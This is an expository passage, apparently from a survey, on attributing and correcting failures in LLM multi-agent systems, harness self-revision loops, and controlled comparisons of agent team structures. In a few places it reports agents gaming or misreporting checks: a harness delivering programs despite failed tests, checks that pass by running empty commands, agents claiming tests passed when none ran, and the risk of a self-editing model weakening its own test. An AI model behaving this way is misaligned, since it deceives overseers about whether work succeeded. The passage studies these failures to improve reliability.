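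| Plan review | The brief with the original request and its attachments | A reviewer reads the brief next to the accountant's note |

Acceptance criteria protect against a wrong brief only if they are not derived from it. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that a task contract could have addressed the fault in most of their failed runs, but they did not test one. The closest measurement is Onagh and Nayebi's experiment with specification templates, which left the size of the benefit unclear.

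A clarifying question is worth the user's time if *pL* > *q*, where *p* is the chance that the answer changes the brief, *L* is the time lost by building the wrong thing and *q* is the time needed to answer. For example, the planner might estimate a 10 percent chance that it has the wrong date. If a wrong program would take up an hour of the owner's time and answering takes two minutes, asking saves four minutes on average. But a planner that has confidently misread the note will put *p* near zero and won't ask.

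Telling agents to ask questions is not enough. In the team that Cemri and colleagues built for AppWorld, the agents in charge of each app had instructions to ask the supervisor for clarification whenever they needed it. Yet the team's logins kept failing because neither the phone agent nor the supervisor raised the question of the username format. A question also has to reach someone with the right information. If the planner has misread which date to use, the coder will get the same wrong date by asking it.

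Some faults in a plan are visible without knowing what the user wants. In their survey of agent operations, Wang and colleagues list circular dependencies, redundant subtasks and agents assigned the wrong tools. A program could find a circular dependency, but finding a missing subtask or a broken constraint requires comparing the plan with the original request. Wang and colleagues recommend checking before execution that a task is complete, but they base this on reports of failures caused by unclear tasks, not on a test of the check. Plan review looks promising for CaptainAgent's garbled tasks, because the user's question and the manager's version of it both existed before the expert agents started.

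### The loop between runs

To make a lasting change to the system, developers or agents can follow these steps:

1. Run the system on a set of tasks, and save each trace with a verdict on the result.
2. Find the part responsible for each failure, and group failures that have the same cause.
3. Propose a change that addresses one cause, such as a new prompt, role, message route, check or piece of harness code.
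4. Run the changed system on the same tasks and on held-out tasks, whose traces played no part in the proposal.
5. Keep the change if the results improve, and discard it if they get worse.
6. Repeat from the new version.

Suppose the shop system's developers collect traces from 50 jobs and find six in which the harness delivered a program despite failed tests. All six reports contain the word "passed", which triggers the shortcut that skips the planner's review. The developers remove the shortcut and rerun all 50 jobs, along with some new ones, to check that the extra reviews cause no other problems.

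### Finding the responsible step

Finding the cause is hard to automate. Most researchers look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the right step. Agent accuracy requires only the right agent, so it is a looser measure when an agent acts many times in a run.

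Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced this task in 2025 with Who&When and its 184 annotated failures. Their best results were 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step. Methods from 2026 do much better:

| Method | Failed runs | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results of 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Whole trace in one prompt, GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
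| BLADE | Who&When, Magentic-One only | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| BLADE | Who&When, CaptainAgent only | 66.7% | 54.0% |

Better models explain little of the gain in step accuracy. Given the whole trace in one prompt, GLM-5.2 found the decisive error step barely more often than the best method of 2025. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the same model first reconstruct how information moved through the run by linking each step to later steps that used its content. The method then looks for steps that may violate the task, traces where their content came from and what later steps did with it, and chooses the decisive error.

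In one run, a web agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12, an assistant compared it with another ranking at step 16, and the system answered at step 19 that the two top tens shared five films, when they shared six. The retrieved table had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant had used the film below it, *Wonder Woman 1984*. DeFA chose step 16 as the source of the error, as the human annotators had. When Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's final stage the same candidate steps and their text but not the links between steps, step accuracy fell from 52.7 to 40.2 percent.

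A link shows where a claim came from, but not whether the receiving agent used it properly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore uses a model to judge whether the receiving agent in each of the most important handoffs introduced, passed on or repaired an error. In one example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. Adding the model's judgements to the links raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in the four sets of runs used to test this.

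Long runs remain difficult. DeFA found the right step in only 17.2 percent of Who&When runs with 33 to 130 steps, which are also the runs that take people longest to read.

### Uncertain labels and planted errors

Some of the remaining misses may be due to uncertain labels in the benchmark. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step (some runs had more than one problem). GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53 percent of the runs with certain labels and 7 percent of those with uncertain labels.

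A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this uncertainty by planting the errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. DeFA found the planted step in 80.3 percent of 300 text runs, but GLM-5.2 with a single prompt found it in 69.7 percent.

Planted errors seem to stand out more than natural ones. Decisions that BLADE flagged as misusing their source were the decisive error 59.5 percent of the time in the planted Magentic-One runs, but 11.9 percent of the time in Who&When. The planted errors could also often be identified from the orchestrator's ledger, which recorded its instructions. In 636 of 811 runs, the planted error was the only event that differed from its ledger entry. Guo and colleagues removed this record before testing any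 method.

Even a correct step label may not identify the design fault. If a message route never delivers the tester's report, the label may mark the coder's loop, and someone still has to notice the broken route.

### Testing a diagnosis by changing the run

A diagnosis based only on a trace is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. DoVer tests the guess by editing the run and continuing it:

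1. A model splits the trace into attempts, each starting with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected step and agent.
3. It writes a correction, either to the plan or to the orchestrator's instruction to another agent.
4. The harness restores the state just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

A diagnosis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three replays succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two replays but make little or no progress. If the agents do not follow the correction, the test is usually inconclusive. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o for both the agents and the diagnoses. The GAIA and AssistantBench tasks involve finding information on the web, and GSM-Plus consists of altered maths word problems.

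| Tasks | Corrections tested | Successful replays | Confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSM-Plus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

The remaining diagnoses were partly confirmed, meaning the agents got further but usually still failed. In one refuted case, DoVer attributed the failure to the web agent not finding a data file and instructed it to open the file. The agent had already opened it, and opening it again changed nothing.

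Ma and colleagues also tried critique at the end of the run, modeled on Self-Refine and CRITIC. Neither method rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. One likely reason is that the agents had already taken many steps based on the original mistake. But the comparison favors DoVer, which tried about four corrections per run and replayed each three times, while the other methods had a single extra pass. Some of DoVer's replays may also have succeeded without the correction's help, since a failed agent can succeed on a second try.

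The inconclusive tests led to lasting repairs to the agent's tools. In one, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down a single page. Other runs failed because the agent could not read PDF files. Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and fixed the PDF handling, and DoVer could then solve three runs that had been inconclusive. Unlike the corrected messages, which had each affected only one run, the new tools were available to every later run.

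### Redesigning ChatDev and AG2 by hand

Cemri and colleagues used their failure labels to redesign two multi-agent systems without changing the underlying model. In ChatDev, the simulated software company, the product officer had been ending discussions with the chief executive too early, so they rewrote the role descriptions to let only the senior agent end a conversation. They also told the testing agent to check edge cases specific to the task.

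They also tried a larger change, which the paper's main text describes as an added check of the high-level objective. The appendix describes a new workflow in which development continues until it reaches a limit or the chief technology officer agent confirms that the program satisfies all reviews. This agent has the customer's task, so it can compare the program with the original request.

| System and test | Original | New role descriptions or prompt | New workflow |
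|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 GSM-Plus problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 GSM-Plus problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The gains of 9.4 and 15.6 points on ChatDev's programming tasks amount to three and five more working programs, too few to rule out chance. The new workflow also allowed extra rounds of work, so its gain may not come from the check. On HumanEval, whose short problems leave less room for design mistakes, the gains were only 0.7 and 1.9 points.

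The AG2 results are averages over six repetitions. The original system had a student agent and an assistant that could run Python. The new prompt was better organized and asked for step-by-step verification. The new workflow had a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. Both changes brought significant gains with GPT-4o, but the new workflow's small gain with GPT-4 was not significant (*p* = 0.4).

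Some of the gain may come from a new instruction in the prompt, which told the agent to answer "None" if a problem lacked the data to solve it. The new verifier had a similar instruction. The original prompt didn't mention this case, and in one trace such a problem had left two AG2 agents repeating themselves without making progress.

The redesign that left fewer failure labels was not always the more accurate one. Cemri and colleagues found that fewer labels remained with the new workflows than with the new prompts in both systems. With GPT-4, however, AG2 solved more problems with the new prompt than with the new workflow.

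### Letting an agent propose the redesign

In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a 2024 project, a model searches for better agent designs. This "meta agent" writes new agents as code, tests them and keeps them in an archive that it draws on for the next design. Later systems also learn from traces. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes Meta-Harness, in which a coding agent reads earlier versions of a harness along with their scores and traces, diagnoses failures and proposes a revision.

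A better diagnosis can lead to a better revision. Deng and colleagues tested this with Trace2Skill, which turns lessons from traces into written instructions for later tasks. They replaced its analysis of failed runs with DeFA, generated instructions from 100 spreadsheet tasks, and tested them on 100 others. In the four settings they tried, accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. The largest gain was from 63 to 78 percent.

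Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, replaced the fixed MAST list with one tailored to each system. Their method, AdaMAST, reads a system's traces and writes named failure codes in three groups, each of which calls for a different repair:

- **System codes** call for a change to the harness or to how it coordinates the agents.
- **Role codes** call for a change to a particular agent's role.
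- **Domain codes** call for more knowledge about the task.

Four LLM annotators then have to agree on how to apply the codes. If they don't, AdaMAST merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again.

The codes guide a search that repeatedly rewrites a multi-agent system's source code and keeps promising versions. A model's free-text descriptions of failures guided the comparison search. Both searches used GPT-5.4-mini, the same starting system and the same number of iterations.

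| Benchmark | Test problems | Starting system | Free-text feedback | AdaMAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench (competition maths and science) | 655 | 84.6% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| Frontier-CS (competitive programming) | 132 | 20.8% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | 40 | 21.3% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| TheoremQA (maths) | 30 | 39.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| DROP (reasoning about passages) | 30 | 80.3% | 88.2% | 91.7% |

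The OlympiadBench result is the strongest because the search never used the 655 test problems. A third search, guided by the fixed MAST list, reached 89.5 percent. AdaMAST led it by about 16 problems, but each search ran only once, so another run could change the order.

This search changed the design itself. According to the codes, at one point agents were ignoring instructions, the refining agent had stopped making progress and solvers were missing edge cases. The next successful version added a check of the final answer, a tournament between solvers and a reminder about edge cases, and the system's score on the problems used for the search rose from 0.40 to 0.50. Later, the codes showed a verifier mismatch and conflicts when the coordinator combined answers. The search then moved the planner to an earlier stage and used the verifier's verdict to raise an answer's score instead of to decide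 whether to accept the answer. These changes helped bring the system's score to 0.55.

### A harness that revises itself

AdaMAST's search can rewrite a whole multi-agent system. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, tested smaller edits, proposed by the same model that runs in the harness. They began with a short prompt and basic tools for files and commands, and repeated the following steps:

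1. The model attempts a set of tasks, and the benchmark's own checker marks each attempt.
2. An evaluation system groups the failures. Two failures belong together only if they match in what the checker rejected, how the agent's behavior contributed and what general habit was behind it.
3. The model receives the groups, a record of behavior worth preserving and a list of earlier edits. It proposes several small edits, each for a different problem.
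4. The evaluation system tests each edit on the original tasks and on held-out tasks.
5. It accepts an edit if neither set gets worse and at least one improves, then merges the accepted edits into the next harness.

Qwen3.5 wrote a script its task required, ran into errors while editing it, deleted it and stopped. After a tool error, an accepted edit now reminds the model to create any missing file. An edit for MiniMax M2.5 interrupts the agent after 50 tool messages with instructions to stop repeating itself, choose the smallest remaining step and run one test.

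The table shows success rates on the held-out tasks before and after these edits. Terminal-Bench covers command-line work, SWE-bench Verified covers bug fixes in real projects, and AppWorld simulates personal apps.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
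| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

All nine results improved, but by very different amounts. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench is one extra success in 66 attempts, while its gain on AppWorld is far too large to be chance. The starting harness was deliberately minimal, so an already refined harness would probably gain less.

The held-out results are also somewhat optimistic because the acceptance rule used scores on these tasks to select edits, even though the model never received their traces. An unbiased estimate requires another set of tasks not used in the search, like the 655 problems in the AdaMAST experiment.

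### Lucky edits and narrow gains

The acceptance rule can let useless edits through. Suppose an edit has no real effect, so that each set of tasks is equally likely to show a gain or a loss, and let *t* be the chance of an exact tie. Each set then shows no loss with probability (1 + *t*)/2. The rule accepts the edit unless both sets tie, so the probability of acceptance is

*P* = ((1 + *t*)/2)² − *t*²

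If *t* is 10 percent, the rule accepts 29 percent of useless edits. Repeating the tests makes harmful edits easier to reject but doesn't solve this problem, because the two versions will still rarely tie. A rule that required a minimum gain would reject more useless edits, but also some small improvements.

An edit can also help less, or not at all, on tasks outside the search that produced it. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an optimizer revised the Claude Code harness using three system-optimization tasks. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks, by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind and by 0.03 when a different model used the harness. There was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. Searching with more tasks may not be enough to fix this. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) found that giving existing methods more tasks did not consistently improve the final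 harness.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that average scores can hide losses on rare but important tasks, and that harness edits can weaken safety or hide failures. It recommends keeping a permanent set of regression tests, trying each new harness on a small share of real work first, and making every change reversible. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that higher-stakes changes need stricter tests than checking that the pass rate has not fallen.

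### The score and the redesigning agent

*Elicitation or Expansion?* writes the aim of harness optimization as

max *J*(*M*, *H*), where *J*(*M*, *H*) = E[*r*(*τ*, *x*)]

Here the model *M* stays fixed, the search varies the harness *H*, and *r* is the score for a trace *τ* on task *x*. *J* is the average score, so the search can detect an improvement only if *r* measures it.

Suppose a search edits the shop system to raise a score *r*, the share of the tester's files that the program handles correctly. The misdated program already has a perfect score, so an edit that made the planner read the accountant's note properly would not raise it. If *r* instead compared the program's totals with the accountant's books, the same edit would raise the score. Choosing *r* is therefore part of the design, and a mistake in it has the same effect as a mistake in a brief.

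In Self-Harness, the agent that proposes changes could edit only certain parts of the harness, such as instructions, tools and limits on tool use. The evaluation system, the rule for grouping failures and the acceptance rule stayed fixed. This prevents the model from raising its score by weakening the test, but the loop also cannot repair a fault in any of these three parts. If the evaluation system passed every attempt, like the checks that Wu found running empty commands, the loop would record no failures and propose no changes.

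Developers can improve the editor itself. *Harness-R1* (2026) trains a model to edit harnesses, using reinforcement learning to reward edits that help another agent complete its tasks. The editor may get better, but its reward still depends on a score that the developers chose.

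## Whether correction improves multi-agent outcomes

A team of agents can correct many of its errors and still produce a worse result than one agent would. The corrected errors may not have mattered, the repairs may have spoiled correct work, or the checking may have used up effort that the task needed. An experiment therefore has to score the finished work, not just count corrections, to show whether correction helps.

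### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a correction step needs:

1. the same model, tools and information with and without the step
2. the same amount of computation with and without it
3. a single agent as a further comparison, since a team may benefit from correction and still do worse than one agent
4. a score for the final result that does not depend on the agents' own judgement.

Differences in the information available to agents are easy to overlook. If a reviewer can search the web and the writer can't, the reviewer may find errors because of the search. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, cite a proof by Ao and colleagues that when two teams differ in both structure and information, it is impossible to attribute any difference in their scores to structure.

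Computation causes a similar problem. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) points out that the usual scores mix the gain from working together with the gain from a larger budget. The two can be separated as follows:

*T* − *S* = (*S*′ − *S*) + (*T* − *S*′)

Here *T* is the team's score, *S* is the score of one ordinary attempt, and *S*′ is the score when the same model spends a similar amount of computation without teamwork. *S*′ − *S* is the gain from computation, and *T* − *S*′ is the gain from teamwork. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debate experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.2 points higher on GSM-Hard with debate than with one ordinary attempt. If *S*′ is the score from isolated self-correction, which used less computation than debate, then computation added 35.4 points and the debate itself lost 2.2.

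### Five team structures

The largest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave five structures the same prompts and tools:

| Structure | How it works | Who can correct an agent's error |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does the whole task | The agent itself |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and the harness joins their outputs without comparing them | The agent itself |
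| Centralized | An orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds and combines their results | The orchestrator |
| Decentralized | Three agents debate for three rounds | The other agents |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange some messages | The orchestrator and the other agents |

The December 2025 version tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, in 180 configurations. The 2026 version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, has six benchmarks and 260 configurations. The models range from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, so all of them are older than current models.

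The table shows a single agent's average success rate and how far above or below it three of the team structures scored.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
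| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

These are relative changes. The gain of 80.8 percent means the share of tasks completed rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, and the loss of 70.0 percent means it fell from 56.8 to 17.0 percent. On Terminal-Bench, where a single agent completed 34.4 percent of the tasks, independent agents did 1.7 percent better and centralized teams did 19.2 percent worse. Across all benchmarks and team structures, the average change was −0.3 percent.

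The two extremes come from different kinds of work. A question about a company's finances splits naturally into news, official filings and business operations, so three agents can cover more material than one. Making an item in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the diorite and crafted the wall. In a centralized team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the last one did any crafting.

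In every row of the table, structures that let agents or an orchestrator check other agents' work did better than independent agents. This is the closest the experiment comes to comparing results with and without correction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of correction. An orchestrator also divides the work, so its advantage may come from better planning. And the harness only joined the independent agents' outputs, although a majority vote might have removed some errors without any communication between agents.

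The budgets also seem less equal than Kim and colleagues describe. The main text reports matched totals, but the appendix lists a limit of 10 iterations for a single agent and up to 45 combined for the agents under an orchestrator. Single agents and centralized teams had almost the same average success rate, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. This larger budget makes the teams' losses stronger evidence against them, but it may also explain some of the gain on Finance Agent.

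Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in centralized teams. In three pairs of models, the team scored 2 to 5 points higher when the stronger model did the work than when it was the orchestrator. With about 100 tasks per team, each difference could be due to chance, but all three were in the same direction. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues' results on code review also favored having the stronger model write the programs.

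### What "17.2 times" measures

In the best-known result of the December 2025 version, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. VentureBeat's *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI* reported this as amplification "compared to the single-agent baseline". A reader could easily conclude that independent agents fail, or make mistakes, 17 times as often as a single agent.

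For failed tasks, that is impossible. A single agent failed 53.4 percent of the time on average, so even a team that failed every task would have less than twice as many failures. The revised paper distinguishes between two measures:

- **Task-level amplification** is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues report values of about 1.1 to 1.3. For independent agents, the published success rates give 63.0/53.4 ≈ 1.18.
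- **Trace-level amplification** is an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work comes from failures of coordination. This is the measure with values of 17.2 and 4.4.

Neither figure is a multiplier on each agent's error rate. If a single agent makes an error in 2 percent of its steps, the figure of 17.2 does not mean that each independent agent makes one in 34 percent. Kim and colleagues counted only 4.6 percent more factual errors with independent agents than with a single agent. Structures with some form of checking had 22.7 percent fewer on average.

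Their figures for specific kinds of error show what the checking caught:

| Kind of error | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting oneself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Accumulated calculation errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Forgetting earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Failed coordination between agents | – | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

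Centralized teams made fewer errors of the first three kinds than single agents did, but they completed about the same share of tasks on average (46.3 percent, compared with 46.6 percent). So checking can remove errors without improving the outcome. One likely reason is that coordination takes more turns (about 28 per task for a centralized team, compared with about 7 for a single agent) and adds coordination failures, which a single agent cannot have.

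The two amplification figures are unchanged in the revision, but they are now weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues assigned each structure one value and used it for every benchmark, so the two new benchmarks don't test those values. In their statistical model, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on success (*p* = 0.658). They now think that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between structures better than the spread of errors does. The lead author, Yubin Kim, had earlier told VentureBeat that the key difference was a checkpoint that intercepts errors before they reach the final output.

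Structures with more amplification lost more on tasks that a single agent already did well, and this narrower finding remained significant in a stricter analysis (*p* = 0.030). The journal abstract reports this effect but omits the figures of 17.2 and 4.4.

### Gains that fade as the single agent improves

The journal version puts more emphasis on another pattern, that the better a single agent performs, the less a team helps. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks.

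This threshold comes from their statistical model. Leaving aside some smaller terms, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*z*

where *z* is how far the single agent's success rate lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect is zero at *z* = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to about 45 percent. Above this level, more agents lower the predicted score.

Newer models that played no part in the estimate show a similar pattern on BrowseComp-Plus:

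| Model | Single agent | Best team | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | +41.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | +38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | +6.7% |

The best teams all reached about the same level, so the model that did best as a single agent gained least from working in a team. The two-rate model of revision could explain this. As a single agent improves, there are fewer wrong results to correct and more right ones to spoil, while the overhead of coordination remains.

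The threshold also correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But each success rate was measured on only 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 percentage points. Chance can also produce some of the pattern, because if a single agent happens to do unusually well on a small set of tasks, the team's gain over it looks smaller.

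The statistical support is weaker than the journal article's title suggests. Because results from the same benchmark are related, Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis with the results grouped into the six benchmarks. The single agent's success rate remained a significant predictor (*p* = 0.004), but this only means that agent systems do better on tasks where a single agent does better. The term for fading gains, which combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents, was no longer significant, as its *p*-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105.

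The 45 percent threshold also has exceptions. Decentralized teams gained on WorkBench even though a single agent scored well above 45 percent, and centralized teams lost on Terminal-Bench even though a single agent scored well below it.

The full statistical model predicts the best structure for 87 percent of held-out configurations, but for the three newer LLMs it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid structure would be best. Its measures of coordination also add little. A model with only the LLM's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0 percent of the variation in success, and the full model explains 37.3 percent. In the journal abstract, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

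Other comparisons have not yet shown which structure is best. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested five structures on 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template. No difference between any two structures remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The structures also used different amounts of computation.

*OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compared a single agent with a team on simulated decisions for a Mars rover. The team had separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. The single agent, which received the complete scenario, was slightly more accurate with both models tested, but the difference was not significant. It was also much faster and used far fewer tokens. Because the experiment did not add or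 remove a correction step, it is better evidence of the extra time and tokens needed to divide the work than of whether correction helps.

### What happened to 3,044 local errors

Average scores do not show how agents handle individual errors. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) followed such errors through 1,828 traces. Just over a thousand came from the MAST collection, and the rest from a web-navigation system and a research system.

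An LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 3,044 "implicit failures", the researchers' term for visible errors that did not by themselves decide the outcome of a run. These errors appeared in 54.3 percent of successful runs and 75.2 percent of failed ones.

| What happened to the error | In successful runs | In failed runs | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent corrected it | 34 (15.1%) | 585 (20.8%) | 20.3% |
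| The same agent worked around it | 23 (10.2%) | 412 (14.6%) | 14.3% |
| An orchestrator redirected the work | 36 (16.0%) | 262 (9.3%) | 9.8% |
| Another agent repaired it | 4 (1.8%) | 38 (1.3%) | 1.4% |
| It spread into later steps | 51 (22.7%) | 485 (17.2%) | 17.6% |
| Trivial or unclear | 77 (34.2%) | 1,037 (36.8%) | 36.6% |

An agent works around an error when it takes a different route without repairing the original mistake. In one trace, an assistant's algebra led to an impossible equation, so it wrote a program to search for the answer instead. In another, an agent failed to extract information from a video, so an orchestrator redirected the work and a web agent found the information online. The trivial cases include retries, ignored actions and runs that ended before the error could matter.

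Agents corrected their own errors far more often than each other's. This does not show that peer review is ineffective, since some systems had few agents that could review the work. AG2's maths system, for example, has only an assistant and a proxy that runs its code.

About 95 percent of the self-corrections occurred in runs that still failed, largely because most runs in the collection failed. But agents also corrected a larger share of their errors in failed runs than in successful ones, and a larger share of errors spread in successful runs. The mix of systems may account for these differences. For instance, one software-repair system contributed 785 errors and no successful runs. Still, there is no evidence in the counts that runs succeed because their agents correct more of these errors.

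This is less surprising because Huang and colleagues' definition of an implicit failure excludes any single error that made a run fail. A failed run can therefore appear in the table with every listed error corrected, because the error that caused the failure is not listed. For the same reason, 20.3 percent is not the share of all errors that agents correct. In the clear cases, agents corrected or bypassed 72.2 percent of the errors, but this figure cannot be compared with the 52 percent in ReInBench, which did not exclude decisive errors.

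Two people checked a sample of 45 traces. Both accepted 64 of the 73 Gemini-listed errors they reviewed, but between them they found 21 that Gemini had missed. Many of these were unsupported claims in long software traces, such as a statement that tests had passed when no agent had run them. Later agents could easily rely on such a claim, so the true share of errors that spread may be higher than 17.6 percent.

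### Replaying a run with one step repaired

Huang and colleagues also tested whether repairing these errors would change the outcome. For each of seven combinations of system and benchmark, they chose 50 successful and 50 failed runs and did the following:

1. They restored the run to the point of a local error.
2. In one replay, they kept the faulty step and let the agents continue.
3. In another, they replaced the faulty step with a repaired version and let the agents continue.
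4. They compared how often the two kinds of replay reached the right answer.

Replaying the failed runs with the faulty step left in shows how many succeed on a second try without any repair. The effect of the repair is the rescue rate (the share of originally failed runs that now succeed) with the repair minus the rescue rate without it.

| System and benchmark | Rescued without repair | Rescued with repair | Difference in points (95% interval) |
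|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
| AG2, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) |
| AG2, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| AG2, GSM-Plus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

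Repairs clearly helped in the first four settings. In the other three, the intervals include zero. Two of those three involve long searches for information, where a later step can go wrong even after a good repair.

On GSM-Plus, nearly half of the failed runs succeeded when replayed with a repair, but 42.1 percent also succeeded when replayed without one. DoVer's 49.0 percent success rate on GSM-Plus came from replays without such a control, so much of it may not be due to the corrections.

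These gains show how much a good repair helps when the agents don't have to make it themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote each repair, and its prompt named the faulty step and explained what was wrong with it. In SecondChance, where agents had to make the repairs themselves, they corrected only about 11 percent of the errors even with a repair plan.

Gemini may also have improved the results by doing more than repairing errors. Although it was prompted to fix only the listed error, it is a stronger model, so its version of a step may include better reasoning or point towards the right answer. The three largest gains were on MMLU, where one improved step can be enough to determine the answer to a multiple-choice question. The experiment had no control in which Gemini rewrote error-free steps, which would show how much of the gain comes from its general ability.

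A repair can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. When Huang and colleagues replayed MetaGPT's originally successful runs, 98.0 percent succeeded again with the faulty step and 91.7 percent with the repaired one. If this loss of 6.3 points is real, and the rates hold for other runs, repairing such errors everywhere would pay only while the system's accuracy is below

46.2/(46.2 + 6.3) ≈ 88 percent

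At 90 percent accuracy, the system would lose about one point. In most other settings, repairs changed the success of these runs by about a point at most. In the rest, the largest changes were a loss of 4.0 points and a gain of 3.7.

### Fewer errors and better results

Local errors can also help choose between finished runs. Huang and colleagues had an LLM judge score each run by the number and severity of its errors, without seeing the correct answer, and kept the run with the lowest score. When Magentic-One made 16 attempts at each GAIA task, this method achieved a success rate of 26.5 percent, compared with 17.7 percent for choosing a run at random. The method requires 16 complete runs and doesn't correct any errors, but it shows that local errors help predict whether a run succeeded.

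Training agents to make fewer local errors had a less consistent effect. Huang and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, with a version that also favored successful runs with fewer and milder errors. Across seven settings, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 3.7 points.

The loss came from a team of agents that discussed GSM-Plus problems. Its errors per task rose by 9 percent, but its errors per thousand tokens fell by 23 percent because its runs were longer. A developer who tracked only errors per thousand tokens would have kept the change, even though it made the team less accurate.

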